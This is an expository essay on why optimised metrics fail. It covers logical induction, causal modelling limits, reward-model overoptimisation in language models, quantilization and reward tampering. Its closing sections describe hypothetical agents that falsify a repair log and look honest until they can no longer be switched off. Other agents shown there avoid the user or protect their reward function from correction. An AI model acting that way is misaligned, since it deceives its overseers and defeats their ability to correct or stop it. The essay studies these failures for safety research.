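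Beliefs are traditionally considered rational if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets that is sure to lose the reasoner money. That standard is too demanding here. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book just by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Logical induction considers only traders whose strategies a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. The reasoner's beliefs, treated as prices, pass the test if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

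Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can pass the test. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one fund, giving later traders less weight and limiting what each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. Such prices always exist because the traders must respond continuously to prices, so a small price change never makes a trader switch suddenly from buying to selling.

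Several guarantees follow from this condition. In the long run, the prices settle and become logically consistent. If some efficient procedure generates an endless list of true, provable claims, the reasoner learns to give each one a high probability on the day the procedure produces it, which may be long before a proof arrives. If 90% of the claims on a list are true but no efficient method can predict which, the reasoner learns to price each at about $0.90. Likewise, if a design passes 90% of a simulator's endless supply of scenarios and no efficient method can predict which, it is sensible to give the design about a 90% chance of passing the next one.

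Another guarantee concerns bias and comes close to the calibration Demski wanted. If the reasoner finds out how earlier claims turned out before it prices the next one, the average gap between its prices and the truth shrinks to zero. This also holds for only the claims it rated highly, such as those it priced above $0.50. Such a reasoner would therefore learn to stop overrating the designs it likes best, if it gets this feedback.

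Without timely feedback, good probabilities can look badly wrong for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine claims grouped in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on. The claims in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to compute. A reasoner is right to give each claim a probability of 50%, but it may then see a billion true ones in a row. Drone designs that share an untested part could also succeed or fail together.

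The greater limitation is that all these guarantees are about the long run, and nobody can say in general how long that is. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable claim, the day after which its price would stay above any given level short of $1. One could then find out whether a claim is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was still below that level after the deadline. No program can decide this for every claim, so no program can calculate the deadlines. An agent that has to choose a drone today therefore gets no assurance from these guarantees about today's estimates. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their algorithm is impractical, uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to reason about next.

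### Causes without chance

The simulator also poses a problem for causal diagrams, because its sixty settings exactly determine everything inside it. In the structural causal models described so far, each variable had a random term. Mateusz notes that inferring the diagram from data requires these terms, since the standard methods can't identify causes among variables that determine one another.

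Those methods rely on two conditions that connect a diagram to the data. The Markov condition requires every independence implied by the diagram to hold in the data. Faithfulness is the converse, requiring the diagram to imply every independence in the data. Garrabrant and Wache (2024) point out in *Factored Space Models* that when some relationships are deterministic, generally no diagram satisfies both.

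The conflict arises, for example, if C is today's temperature in Celsius, F is the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and S is ice cream sales, which rise in hot weather. Once we know F, learning C adds no information about S, so faithfulness rules out an arrow between C and S. The same argument with C and F swapped rules out an arrow between F and S. S is then connected to neither variable, so the Markov condition implies that sales are independent of temperature, which is false.

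Nobody would deliberately put both temperature scales in one diagram, but the same problem arises whenever a model describes something at two levels of detail. For example, a drone's average speed is a deterministic function of its speeds at each moment, and the overall pass rate is a function of the individual results.

Factored space models start from separate factors, such as the sixty settings, and treat every other quantity as a function of them. Two quantities are structurally independent if they are independent under every distribution in which the factors are independent of each other. For example, a quantity that depends only on the first ten settings is structurally independent of one that depends only on the next ten. C and F depend on the same factors, so the model can include both without contradiction.

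The idea also separates structural independence from coincidence. For example, if X is 1 when two fair coins match and 0 when they don't, X is independent of the first coin, but only because the second coin is fair. If the second coin lands heads 60% of the time, seeing heads on the first makes a match more likely. The independence in the fair case is therefore a coincidence, and in a model built from the two coins it would not count as evidence that X and the first coin are unrelated.

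This gives an agent a better way to express what it knows about a deterministic system, but the sum over 2^60 scenarios still has just as many terms.

### Enough data, too little time

In the simulator, the agent already had the right causal model. Limited computation can also stop an agent from finding the right model, even when its data contain the answer. Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, regards this as the main reason why causal failures are harder to avoid than regressional and extremal ones. Searching less hard, or checking the results before going further, can help with the other two. He argues that caution helps less with causal failures, because an agent that tries to keep its side effects small predicts them with the same faulty model. If it doesn't know that the birds eating the crops also eat other pests, it will predict that killing the birds has only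 small side effects.

Manheim claims that inferring causal structure is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for solving every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

*Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Heckerman and Meek, 2004) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given probability distribution can be represented exactly by a Bayesian network with no more than a given number of parameters. A Bayesian network is a diagram of the same form as a causal diagram, with a table of probabilities for each variable. More data would not remove the difficulty, because the problem already supplies the distribution that an unlimited sample would reveal.

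Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 different diagrams, more than the simulator has scenarios. The theorem implies that no shortcut will work in every case, unless many other problems turn out to be easy too. The number of diagrams alone wouldn't show this, since a computer can sort a thousand names without trying every order.

The result is still weaker than Manheim's use of it suggests. It concerns the worst cases, and the problem facing a particular school or factory may be easy. It is also about finding a compact description of a distribution, which isn't quite the same as finding causes. For example, a network with an arrow from the barometer reading to the air pressure fits the observations as well as one with the arrow from the pressure to the reading, which is the true causal direction.

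Most importantly, an agent seldom needs the whole diagram. The teacher can choose between tutoring and drilling after trying each on a different group. Manheim anticipates this argument and responds that even randomised trials don't reveal causal structure well unless they test every combination of factors. With 20 yes-or-no factors, there are 2^20 combinations, about a million. This is a serious obstacle if the factors interact in complicated ways, but much less of one if most act separately.

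When a commenter asked in what sense the problem was NP-hard, Manheim answered that computational complexity was not his field and that he might be wrong. He also acknowledged that an AI system might avoid the difficulty by recognising where it doesn't understand the causes and taking extra care there. So the result supports the modest conclusion that some agents will remain ignorant of causes that a faster reasoner could find in the same data. Mateusz's remark that ignorance and limited computation blur together is most convincing in these cases, because the limited computation produces the ignorance.

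Bayesian updating can take just as much computation, but sometimes it is trivial. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, G follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and M is G plus or minus 10 with equal probability. An option with an M of 10.8 almost certainly has a G of 0.8, and one with an M of −8.5 almost certainly has a G of 1.5. The agent can work out with a little arithmetic that it should take the option with the far lower M.

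But if sixty unknown yes-or-no facts could affect the score, a direct calculation has to consider 2^60 combinations, and the agent has the same problem it had with the simulator. Many problems have structure that shortens the calculation, but Demski and Garrabrant note that exact Bayesian estimates are very often intractable in the cases people care about. The agent then has to approximate, and it again selects for error.

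### Does training always leave a gap?

Machine learning combines both kinds of limit, and Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that they make some departure from the intended objective inevitable. Their target is the assumption that a trained model actually optimises the objective its developers specified. They divide the shortfall into three parts, which are easiest to see with invented numbers for a program that recognises insects in photographs:

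| Program | Error rate on all photographs | What the increase is called | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 2% | – | – |
| Best that a network of this size can represent | 3% | Approximation error | Limited size |
| Best on the training photographs | 5% | Estimation error | Limited data |
| The one that training produces | 6% | Optimisation error | Limited computing time |

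Approximation and optimisation errors come from limited computation, and estimation error comes from ignorance. Maier and colleagues treat estimation error as more consequential than the other two because it changes what the program is learning to do. If nearly all the insects in the training photographs sit on leaves, a program that looks for leaves does well in training but then misses an insect on a bare table. More computing time would not help, since the photographs don't show whether the insect or the leaf matters. This is another reason to treat ignorance and limited computation as separate sources of failure.

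They are right that there is normally some gap. As we would expect from the reduction, all three errors would vanish with unlimited size, computing time and data, but no real project has those. But they are wrong to claim that none of the three errors can be negative. The program that does best on the training photographs needn't do best on all photographs, so stopping training early may give an error rate of 4.5% instead of 5%, which makes the optimisation error −0.5 points. Less computation therefore sometimes gives a better result, and developers often stop early for this reason.

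A program can also fall short of the ideal without the metric having failed. Choosing the program with a 6% error rate was not a mistake if nobody could have built a better one with the same photographs and computers.

Maier and colleagues rely on the theorems about tails to argue that a gap can lead to serious harm. They argue that nobody can know the tails of the difference between M and G for a general-purpose AI system, and that this difference can grow in the many respects the metric leaves out. They therefore consider it a plausible default that further optimisation lowers G. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

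Heavy tails alone can make further optimisation lower G, but only back towards the average of all options. Thomas and Kwa showed that selecting on M is never worse than picking at random if the error is independent of the goal. Optimisation can do more harm than that only if large errors are also more common where the goal is lower. This may well be true of some AI systems, particularly if neglecting what the metric omits is an easy way to raise the score, but not knowing the distribution isn't evidence that it is true.

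Not all errors from limited computation have dangerous tails, either. In the simulator, the best-looking of a million equally good designs would have an estimated pass rate about 4.6 points above its true one, compared with 3.1 points for the best of a thousand. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of designs searched because random sampling produces light-tailed errors.

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit optimisation, either by stopping it early or by restricting what the model can represent. Developers who do this deliberately accept more errors from limited computation in the hope of reducing the harm done by a wrong objective. The effect depends on which computation they restrict. The agent with the simulator would have done better if it had considered fewer designs, or if it had spent another 1,000 runs checking the winner.

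## Why does stronger optimisation often make the failure worse?

A thorough search often does more damage than a cursory one, as with the drone designs, even though too little computation can also make a metric fail. Both can be true because an agent can use extra computation either to work out how good an option is for the goal G or to look through more options for one with a high metric M.

Suppose a program picks lesson plans for a school. G is how much pupils learn from a plan, in standard deviations above the average plan, and M is their exam score on the same scale. For 999 plans in every 1,000, M equals G. The other is a trick, such as drilling pupils on a leaked exam paper, which scores higher than any ordinary plan but teaches no more than an average one. The program draws plans at random and picks the one with the highest M. It can also check a plan first, by trying it on a small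 group and testing them with unfamiliar questions, and discard it if it is a trick.

| Plans searched | Chance of finding a trick | Average G without checks | Average G with checks | Checks needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 | 1.54 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 | 2.51 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 | 3.24 | 2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 3.85 | 11 |

Without checks, G rises at first because the program finds better honest plans, then falls because it becomes almost certain to find a trick. With checks, G keeps rising. With 1,000 plans, an average of two checks raises G from 1.19 to 3.24. Predicting the exam scores more precisely would not help, because the trick does produce a high score.

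Limited computation therefore causes failure when it stops an agent from evaluating the goal, but prevents failure when it stops the agent from finding tricks. This is consistent with the reduction, under which a fully informed agent does no worse by searching further. The program without checks lacks information about which plans are tricks, and this does more harm the harder it searches.

### A metric that leaves something out

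Tricks are rare in this example, and the program has to come across one. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a more systematic kind of damage, using a model with no uncertainty. A person wants more of several features of the world, but resources are limited, so the features can't all be high at once. Each feature also has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a metric, M, that rises with some of the features and ignores the rest. The robot then changes the world step by step until M is as high as it can go.

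Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting M and use the freed resources to raise a feature that M includes. This would increase M, so M can't have been at its maximum.

In one example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Their goal, G, is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the metric, because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure.

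Suppose that no feature can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 3 for each feature in the metric and 6 for each of the others, so G is 18. If it shifts resources evenly, G rises to its maximum of 20, where all four features are 5. M can still rise beyond that point, and it peaks when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. G is then only 14.1.

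The robot isn't wrong about anything that affects M, so the fault lies in the choice of metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that engineering and cognitive limits prevent people from listing everything they care about. Under the reduction, these limits can count as limited computation. The reduction fits less well if the designers know exactly what is missing but can't measure it.

### Happiness and beauty

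Neth uses a smaller example to examine when such a metric does harm. There are two features, say happiness x and beauty y, and neither can be negative. True utility is G = x + y, but only happiness is easy to measure, so M = x. A state is feasible if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources, one path to the highest M is:

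| Stage | x (the metric) | y | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| All beauty given up | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

In the last step, one unit of beauty is lost in exchange for 0.08 units of happiness. In the best feasible state, x and y are both about 3.32, which gives a G of 6.64.

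If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the final state is the same, but G rises from 4 to 4.25. Someone who compared only the start and the end would conclude that the metric had worked. This is still a metric failure, because anyone who knew G and the resource constraint could have chosen a state where G is 6.64.

The example also suggests that being unable to measure a feature matters less to someone who knows what the optimiser must give up to raise M. Starting from (3, 3), a person who can't measure beauty but knows the constraint could tell the robot to stop at x = 3.58. The robot can get that far without reducing beauty, and G is then within 0.06 of its maximum.

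### What makes an incomplete metric harmful?

Driving the omitted features to their minimum isn't necessarily bad, since they might hardly matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition. For any level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least that level, ignoring the features' lowest possible values, must be compact. Here, that means the set includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction either violates the resource constraint or makes the world bad. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete metric would push G below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough.

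Neth objects that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted feature may not be able to fall low enough. His example satisfies the condition, but G still rises when the world starts at (2, 2), because beauty can't go below zero. The condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit, and surely a metric can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1, ranks all the states in the same order. Optimising x therefore does the same kind of harm, but the condition no longer holds.

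He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every feasible state with the highest true utility, so maximising the metric never leads to the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's, so maximising the metric eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. In his example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts, because the best state contains some beauty. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where G is 6 and no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but not at (2, 2).

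These conditions also assume less about utility. Minimal Balance needs only a fact about which states are best, and Actual Balance needs only a ranking. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming the harm, since it requires that losing a certain feature altogether would leave us worse off. The theorem then shows that the optimiser will remove that feature, but only in the long run, and it doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

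Neth describes a dilemma between a true utility function that is too complicated to use and a simpler one that eventually does harm. This is the choice between evaluating more accurately and searching again. Whether a better evaluation is worth the effort depends on how much utility the simple metric loses. In his example, optimising the simple metric ends in a state with a true utility of 4.25, which is 2.39 below the best state's 6.64. Finding and maximising true utility instead would therefore be worthwhile if the effort used up no more than 2.39 units of utility.

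### How much must a metric convey?

If omissions are the problem, one could try to tell the agent more about the goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a metric would need before a very capable agent could safely maximise it.

Marklund and colleagues start by comparing two agents that don't know the goal. The first also knows nothing about the world, like a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. It is useless but harmless. The second understands the world perfectly but maximises a metric unrelated to what people want, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the performance of these two.

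Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the goal that the metric must contain to keep an agent above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the threshold is above the performance of an agent with an unrelated metric.

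A simplified version of their proof explains the division by p. Imagine 1,000 boxes of possible outcomes, of which only one will turn out to be open. The designer has to fix the metric in advance, but the agent finds out which box is open before it acts. One outcome in 100 is safe. If the agent is to reach a safe outcome at least half the time, the top-scoring outcome must be safe in about half of the boxes. For each box this takes at least

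D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

and 1,000 boxes therefore take about 2,330 bits. The designer is writing a contingency plan, and most of it will never be used.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent is scored on how few power cuts occur, it may loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which makes small cuts rarer but a catastrophic blackout more likely. They estimate that describing one possible future of the grid might take terabytes, and that a plan for the grid might have to cover millions or billions of futures.

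The conclusion depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. With a million boxes and one safe outcome in a billion, the same calculation gives about 14 million bits, or less than 2 megabytes. This is only a minimum, but it is a manageable amount. The calculation reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are so rare that almost every conceivable future is bad. That may be true, since most conceivable records of a grid's future are gibberish, but people can rule out all the gibberish with one short description.

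The theorem excludes such shortcuts because it assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but the value of one group still reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. They also assume that the metric depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about, and that nobody can revise the metric once the agent starts learning about its environment.

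Under those assumptions, the agent knows its environment completely and always finds the action with the highest M. It fails only because it knows too little about the goal. This supports the reduction but not Mateusz's key principle, which covers only causal mistakes.

### Why a weaker agent can do better

A second theorem in the same paper concerns agents with limited capabilities. The agent now starts from a set of harmless policies, the best that someone ignorant of both the world and the goal could choose. It departs from them only as far as the metric makes this worthwhile, by maximising

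λ × (expected M) − (KL divergence from the harmless policies)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can convey, there is some metric within that limit, and some level of pressure, with which the agent does better on average than the harmless policies. The only further condition is that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law.

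The result makes sense if we think of a poor metric as a hint about which of several harmless policies is better. The hint has some value to an agent that only slightly favours policies that fit it. An agent that searches every possible policy for the best fit will probably choose one the designer never considered. But the theorem shows only that a suitable metric and level of optimisation pressure exist, and a designer would still have to find them.

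### Overoptimisation in language models

Experiments show a similar rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as G. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose scores served as M. They then optimised a language model for M, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest M.

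They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the average G fits the formula

G = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. This rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, G would peak with about 150 answers, and choosing from 24 million would be no better than taking the first. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d.

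Their other results fit the distinction between evaluating and searching. Larger reward models, which put more computation into judging each answer, had a smaller β, so G fell less. Using four times as many comparisons also improved G substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference, which suggests that the smaller models lacked information rather than training time. But a language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. A larger optimiser is therefore not always more dangerous, though they tried only two sizes.

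Independent normal noise alone never makes G fall, so something else must explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal effects, because optimisation produces answers unlike those they trained the reward models on. They also warn that their G is a model's score, so the experiment leaves out any gap between human judgements and what people want.

Some training methods use human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when the language model GPT-4 judges the answers. Penalising long answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

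The most recent follow-up asks how far one can optimise with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If C is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the average gain in G can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pC)))

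where p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given question. The first limit, K, applies because a policy close to the original can't favour the best answers very strongly. The second applies because C comparisons involve at most 2C answers. An answer that appears in none of them is, as far as anyone can tell, average, so the policy can do no better than to pick the best of those that do appear.

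Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as G, smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as M, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Under the formula, more data allows very little extra optimisation. Ignoring p, doubling the useful K requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. The bound levels off rather than falling, so it can show when further search becomes useless, but other effects must explain why further search does harm.

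### How often does it happen elsewhere?

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in small artificial environments, such as grids in which an agent moves from square to square. They generated random pairs of reward functions as G and M, varied how similar the two were, and optimised M with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, G ended below a level it had reached earlier. The decline was therefore common but far from universal, although the percentage depends on how they generated the rewards.

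Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat sides, and every reward function rises steadily in one direction. An optimiser moves in the direction in which M rises until it hits a side, then slides along that side.

Let M = 3x + y and G = x + 3y, where x and y can't be negative and x + y ≤ 4. Starting from (0, 0), the optimiser moves in a straight line to (3, 1), where it reaches the boundary with M = 10 and G = 6. It then moves along the boundary to (4, 0), which raises M to 12 but lowers G to 4. If G were 2x + y instead, which points in nearly the same direction as M, it would keep rising along the boundary, from 7 to 8.

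As in Neth's example, the metric M and the goal G can improve together until the agent runs into a constraint. After that, the agent can only raise M by trading one thing for another, and whether the trade is good depends on how M differs from G.

### Knowing when to stop

An obvious remedy is early stopping, which means halting the optimisation before G begins to fall. Anyone who could measure G would know exactly when to stop, but they would hardly need a metric, so each version of early stopping relies on knowledge other than a measurement of G.

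Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires an upper limit on the angle between M and G. The agent stops when the gain in M per unit of distance drops below the steepest possible gain multiplied by the sine of that limit. In the two-coordinate example, the angle is about 53°, whose sine is 0.8, and the steepest gain is 3.16. With that angle as the limit, the agent should stop once the gain drops below 0.8 × 3.16 = 2.53. This happens at the boundary, because M rises by 3.16 per unit on the way there but only 1.41 along it.

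The rule prevented any decline in all the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as going further would lower the score on any goal within the permitted angle. Someone who knows only that the angle is at most 53° must stop at the boundary even if the goal is really 2x + y, and so gets 7 instead of 8. If they wrongly believe the angle is at most 20°, they go on to (4, 0), and the rule doesn't protect them.

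For language models, the formula from Aouad and colleagues suggests setting the permitted KL divergence according to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The developer knows that number, which makes the rule easier to use, but also needs to know how far the comparisons carry over to new questions. In the OpenAI experiments, penalising KL divergence during training had much the same effect on G as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

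Neth suggests a version for people who can tell whether things are getting better or worse, even if not by how much. They optimise the best metric they have, stop when true utility starts to fall, and look for a better metric. In his example, someone who started at (3, 3) would stop soon after G reached 6.58. He acknowledges that even this can be hard to know, because the harm may appear only after a delay, or G may fall for an unrelated reason such as a natural disaster. If the optimiser is an AI system, it must also let people switch it off.

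One can also change the metric along the way instead of stopping for good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the utility gained by spending slightly more resources on it. They prove that if the metric always consists of the most and least sensitive features, and the robot leaves the others alone, the world approaches the best possible state. Neth's example has only two features, and the less plentiful one is always more sensitive. So the person would tell the robot to shift resources from happiness to beauty whenever happiness was more plentiful, and back whenever it was less plentiful. But this requires the person to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and Neth points out that someone who could do that would have little reason to use a metric.

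### Picking at random from the better plans

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search itself. Marklund and colleagues list it among the ways to limit optimisation. The agent starts with plans from a source that people already trust, such as the lesson plans that teachers at the school use. It ranks them by M, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random.

A quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the plans, so no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If q is 1%, an event that had a one-in-a-million chance under the original plans now has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. A limit on KL divergence alone doesn't guarantee this. This quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, but a different policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of that event to about 38%.

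With the lesson plans from the start of the section, where one in 1,000 is a trick and the tricks have the highest scores, the results without any checks are:

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of picking a trick | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

The agent doesn't have to know which plans are tricks, but whoever chooses q must have some idea of how common they are. With q at 1%, the agent does slightly better than the unchecked search through 100 plans, but at 0.1% it can choose only tricks. The risk also builds up over repeated choices, so a 1% chance of a trick each time becomes a 63% chance of at least one in 100 independent choices.

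The strength of the guarantee depends on the original source of plans. If a program invents the plans, nobody may know how many are tricks, and multiplying an unknown risk by 1/q gives no assurance. The risk is easier to estimate if all the plans come from teachers, but then the agent will never pick a plan that no teacher would have used.

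## What if the optimiser understands the measuring process and exploits it?

The program that picked lesson plans found tricks by chance, but an agent that understands how its metric works can look for them on purpose. Suppose a robot repairs machines in a factory. G is the number of working machines, and M is the number of repairs recorded in a file. The designer rewards the robot for M, so its utility U is M. In an hour, the robot can either repair two machines, which adds 2 to both G and M, or type three false repairs into the file, which adds 3 to M and nothing to G.

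When the robot doesn't know it can edit the file, it repairs machines, and G rises by 2. Once it learns that it can, it edits the file instead, and G doesn't rise. The robot learned something true and drew the right conclusion from it. If the reduction is correct, causal knowledge should prevent metric failures, but here it seems to have caused one.

The robot can switch suddenly from repairing to editing the file. Suppose it thinks that editing will work with probability p and will otherwise achieve nothing. Editing is then worth 3p and repairing is worth 2, so the robot edits only if p is above 2/3. As it gathers evidence and p rises from 0 to 0.66, it keeps repairing, but at 0.67 it stops. Months of good work therefore don't show that the robot will keep making repairs.

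*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further and argues that interfering with the reward is the rational choice for any agent that is serious about maximising reward. Such an agent would also want to stop people from switching it off. Suppose the robot has 100 hours, and if it edits the file while people can still switch it off, they will do so an hour later. Editing at once earns it 3, and repairing throughout earns 100 × 2 = 200. But if nobody can switch it off after hour 40, it can repair until then, which looks exactly like honest work, and edit for the remaining 60 hours. This earns 40 × 2 + 60 × 3 = 260.

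The argument applies to an agent that plans over its whole future and maximises the sum of its rewards. The same paper contrasts this agent with a simpler one that associates high rewards with the actions people want. Training could produce either, or something in between.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Designers can look for such incentives before they build anything. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) do this with causal influence diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They use "reward tampering" to mean that an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward.

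A causal influence diagram is a causal diagram with three types of node. A decision node, drawn as a square, is a variable the agent sets. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, is a variable the agent tries to maximise. All other variables are chance nodes, drawn as circles. Solid arrows into chance and utility nodes show causal influence, and dotted arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it decides. The chance and utility nodes have rules, as in a structural causal model, but the agent supplies the decision node's rule by choosing the policy with the highest expected total utility.

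An agent has an instrumental goal to influence a variable X if it can influence X and doing so would increase its utility. This requires a directed path, meaning a chain of arrows all pointing forwards, that runs from a decision through X to a utility node. The robot has two such paths:

I → machines → file → U

I → file → U

The second path bypasses the machines, which is what makes tampering possible.

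*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that this graphical test is sound and complete. If no path runs through X, no agent with that diagram has an incentive to control X. If there is a path, at least some rules that fit the diagram create an incentive, but the actual rules may not, so the diagram alone can't establish that the incentive exists. For example, if typing in false repairs added only 1 to the file, the diagram would be the same but the robot would keep repairing machines.

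### Rocks and diamonds

In the main example from the 2019 paper, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds there but not rocks, so G is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks. A computer calculates the agent's reward from two stored numbers, the reward per diamond and the reward per rock. These start out wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. They change to the right values if the agent visits the user, who stands on its way. The agent can also flip the sign of either number by standing on a certain tile.

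Let S be the positions of everything on the grid, F the stored reward function and U the reward, with subscripts for time steps. The agent's first decision, I₁, can affect its reward by several paths:

| Path | What the agent does | Does the designer want this? |
|---|---|---|
| I₁ → S₂ → U₂ | Pushes an object into the goal area and gets the reward | Yes |
| I₁ → S₂ → S₃ → U₃ | Moves an object closer, so that it can push it in later | Yes |
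| I₁ → F₂ → U₂ | Flips a stored number, so that the same objects earn more | No |
| I₁ → F₂ → F₃ → U₃ | Flips a number now and benefits from it later | No |
| I₁ → S₂ → F₃ → U₃ | Walks around the user, so that the numbers stay wrong | No |

The designer cares about where the objects are, and hardly ever about F for its own sake, so every path through F is a reason to worry. Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. An ordinary agent sets the reward per diamond and per rock to +1 and pushes all three objects into the goal area. Its reward is 3, but G is 1 − 2 = −1.

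### Changing the objective

Everitt and colleagues compare several objectives that remove the paths through F. With one diamond and two rocks, the results would be:

| What the agent maximises | What it does | G |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from whatever function is in place at the time | Sets both numbers to +1 and pushes everything in | −1 |
| Reward from its current function, anticipating that its aims may change | Avoids the user and pushes in both rocks | −2 |
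| Reward from its current function, ignoring that its aims may change | Passes the user and pushes in the diamond | 1 |
| Reward from the intended function, which it infers from the user | Goes to the user, then pushes in the diamond | 1 |
| Reward from the function that would exist if it had followed a harmless policy | Pushes in the diamond | 1 |

An agent that judges all future states by its current function gains nothing directly from changing the stored numbers. But changing them would still affect its later decisions (I₁ → F₂ → I₂ → S₃ → U₃), because with a different function it would pursue something else. An agent that anticipates this protects its current function, even from correction. In the example this is worse than tampering, because the agent faithfully pursues the wrong goal.

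The third agent plans as if it would always follow its current function, so it has no reason to avoid the user or flip the numbers. This works only if F affects the world solely through the agent's actions, and if the reward for a state doesn't depend on which function is in place at the time. The first condition fails if other people can read F, and the agent might then change F to convince them that it will cooperate. For the agent that protects its function, F must also carry no useful information about how the world works.

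The fourth agent treats the intended function as a hidden fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. It can't alter that fact, but it has an incentive to get better evidence, and it might do so by interrogating the user forcefully. Its conclusions also depend heavily on its prior and on its assumptions about how corrections relate to the user's intent. The designer has to supply these assumptions, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn them from its data. If they are wrong, the agent may dismiss a good correction as uninformative.

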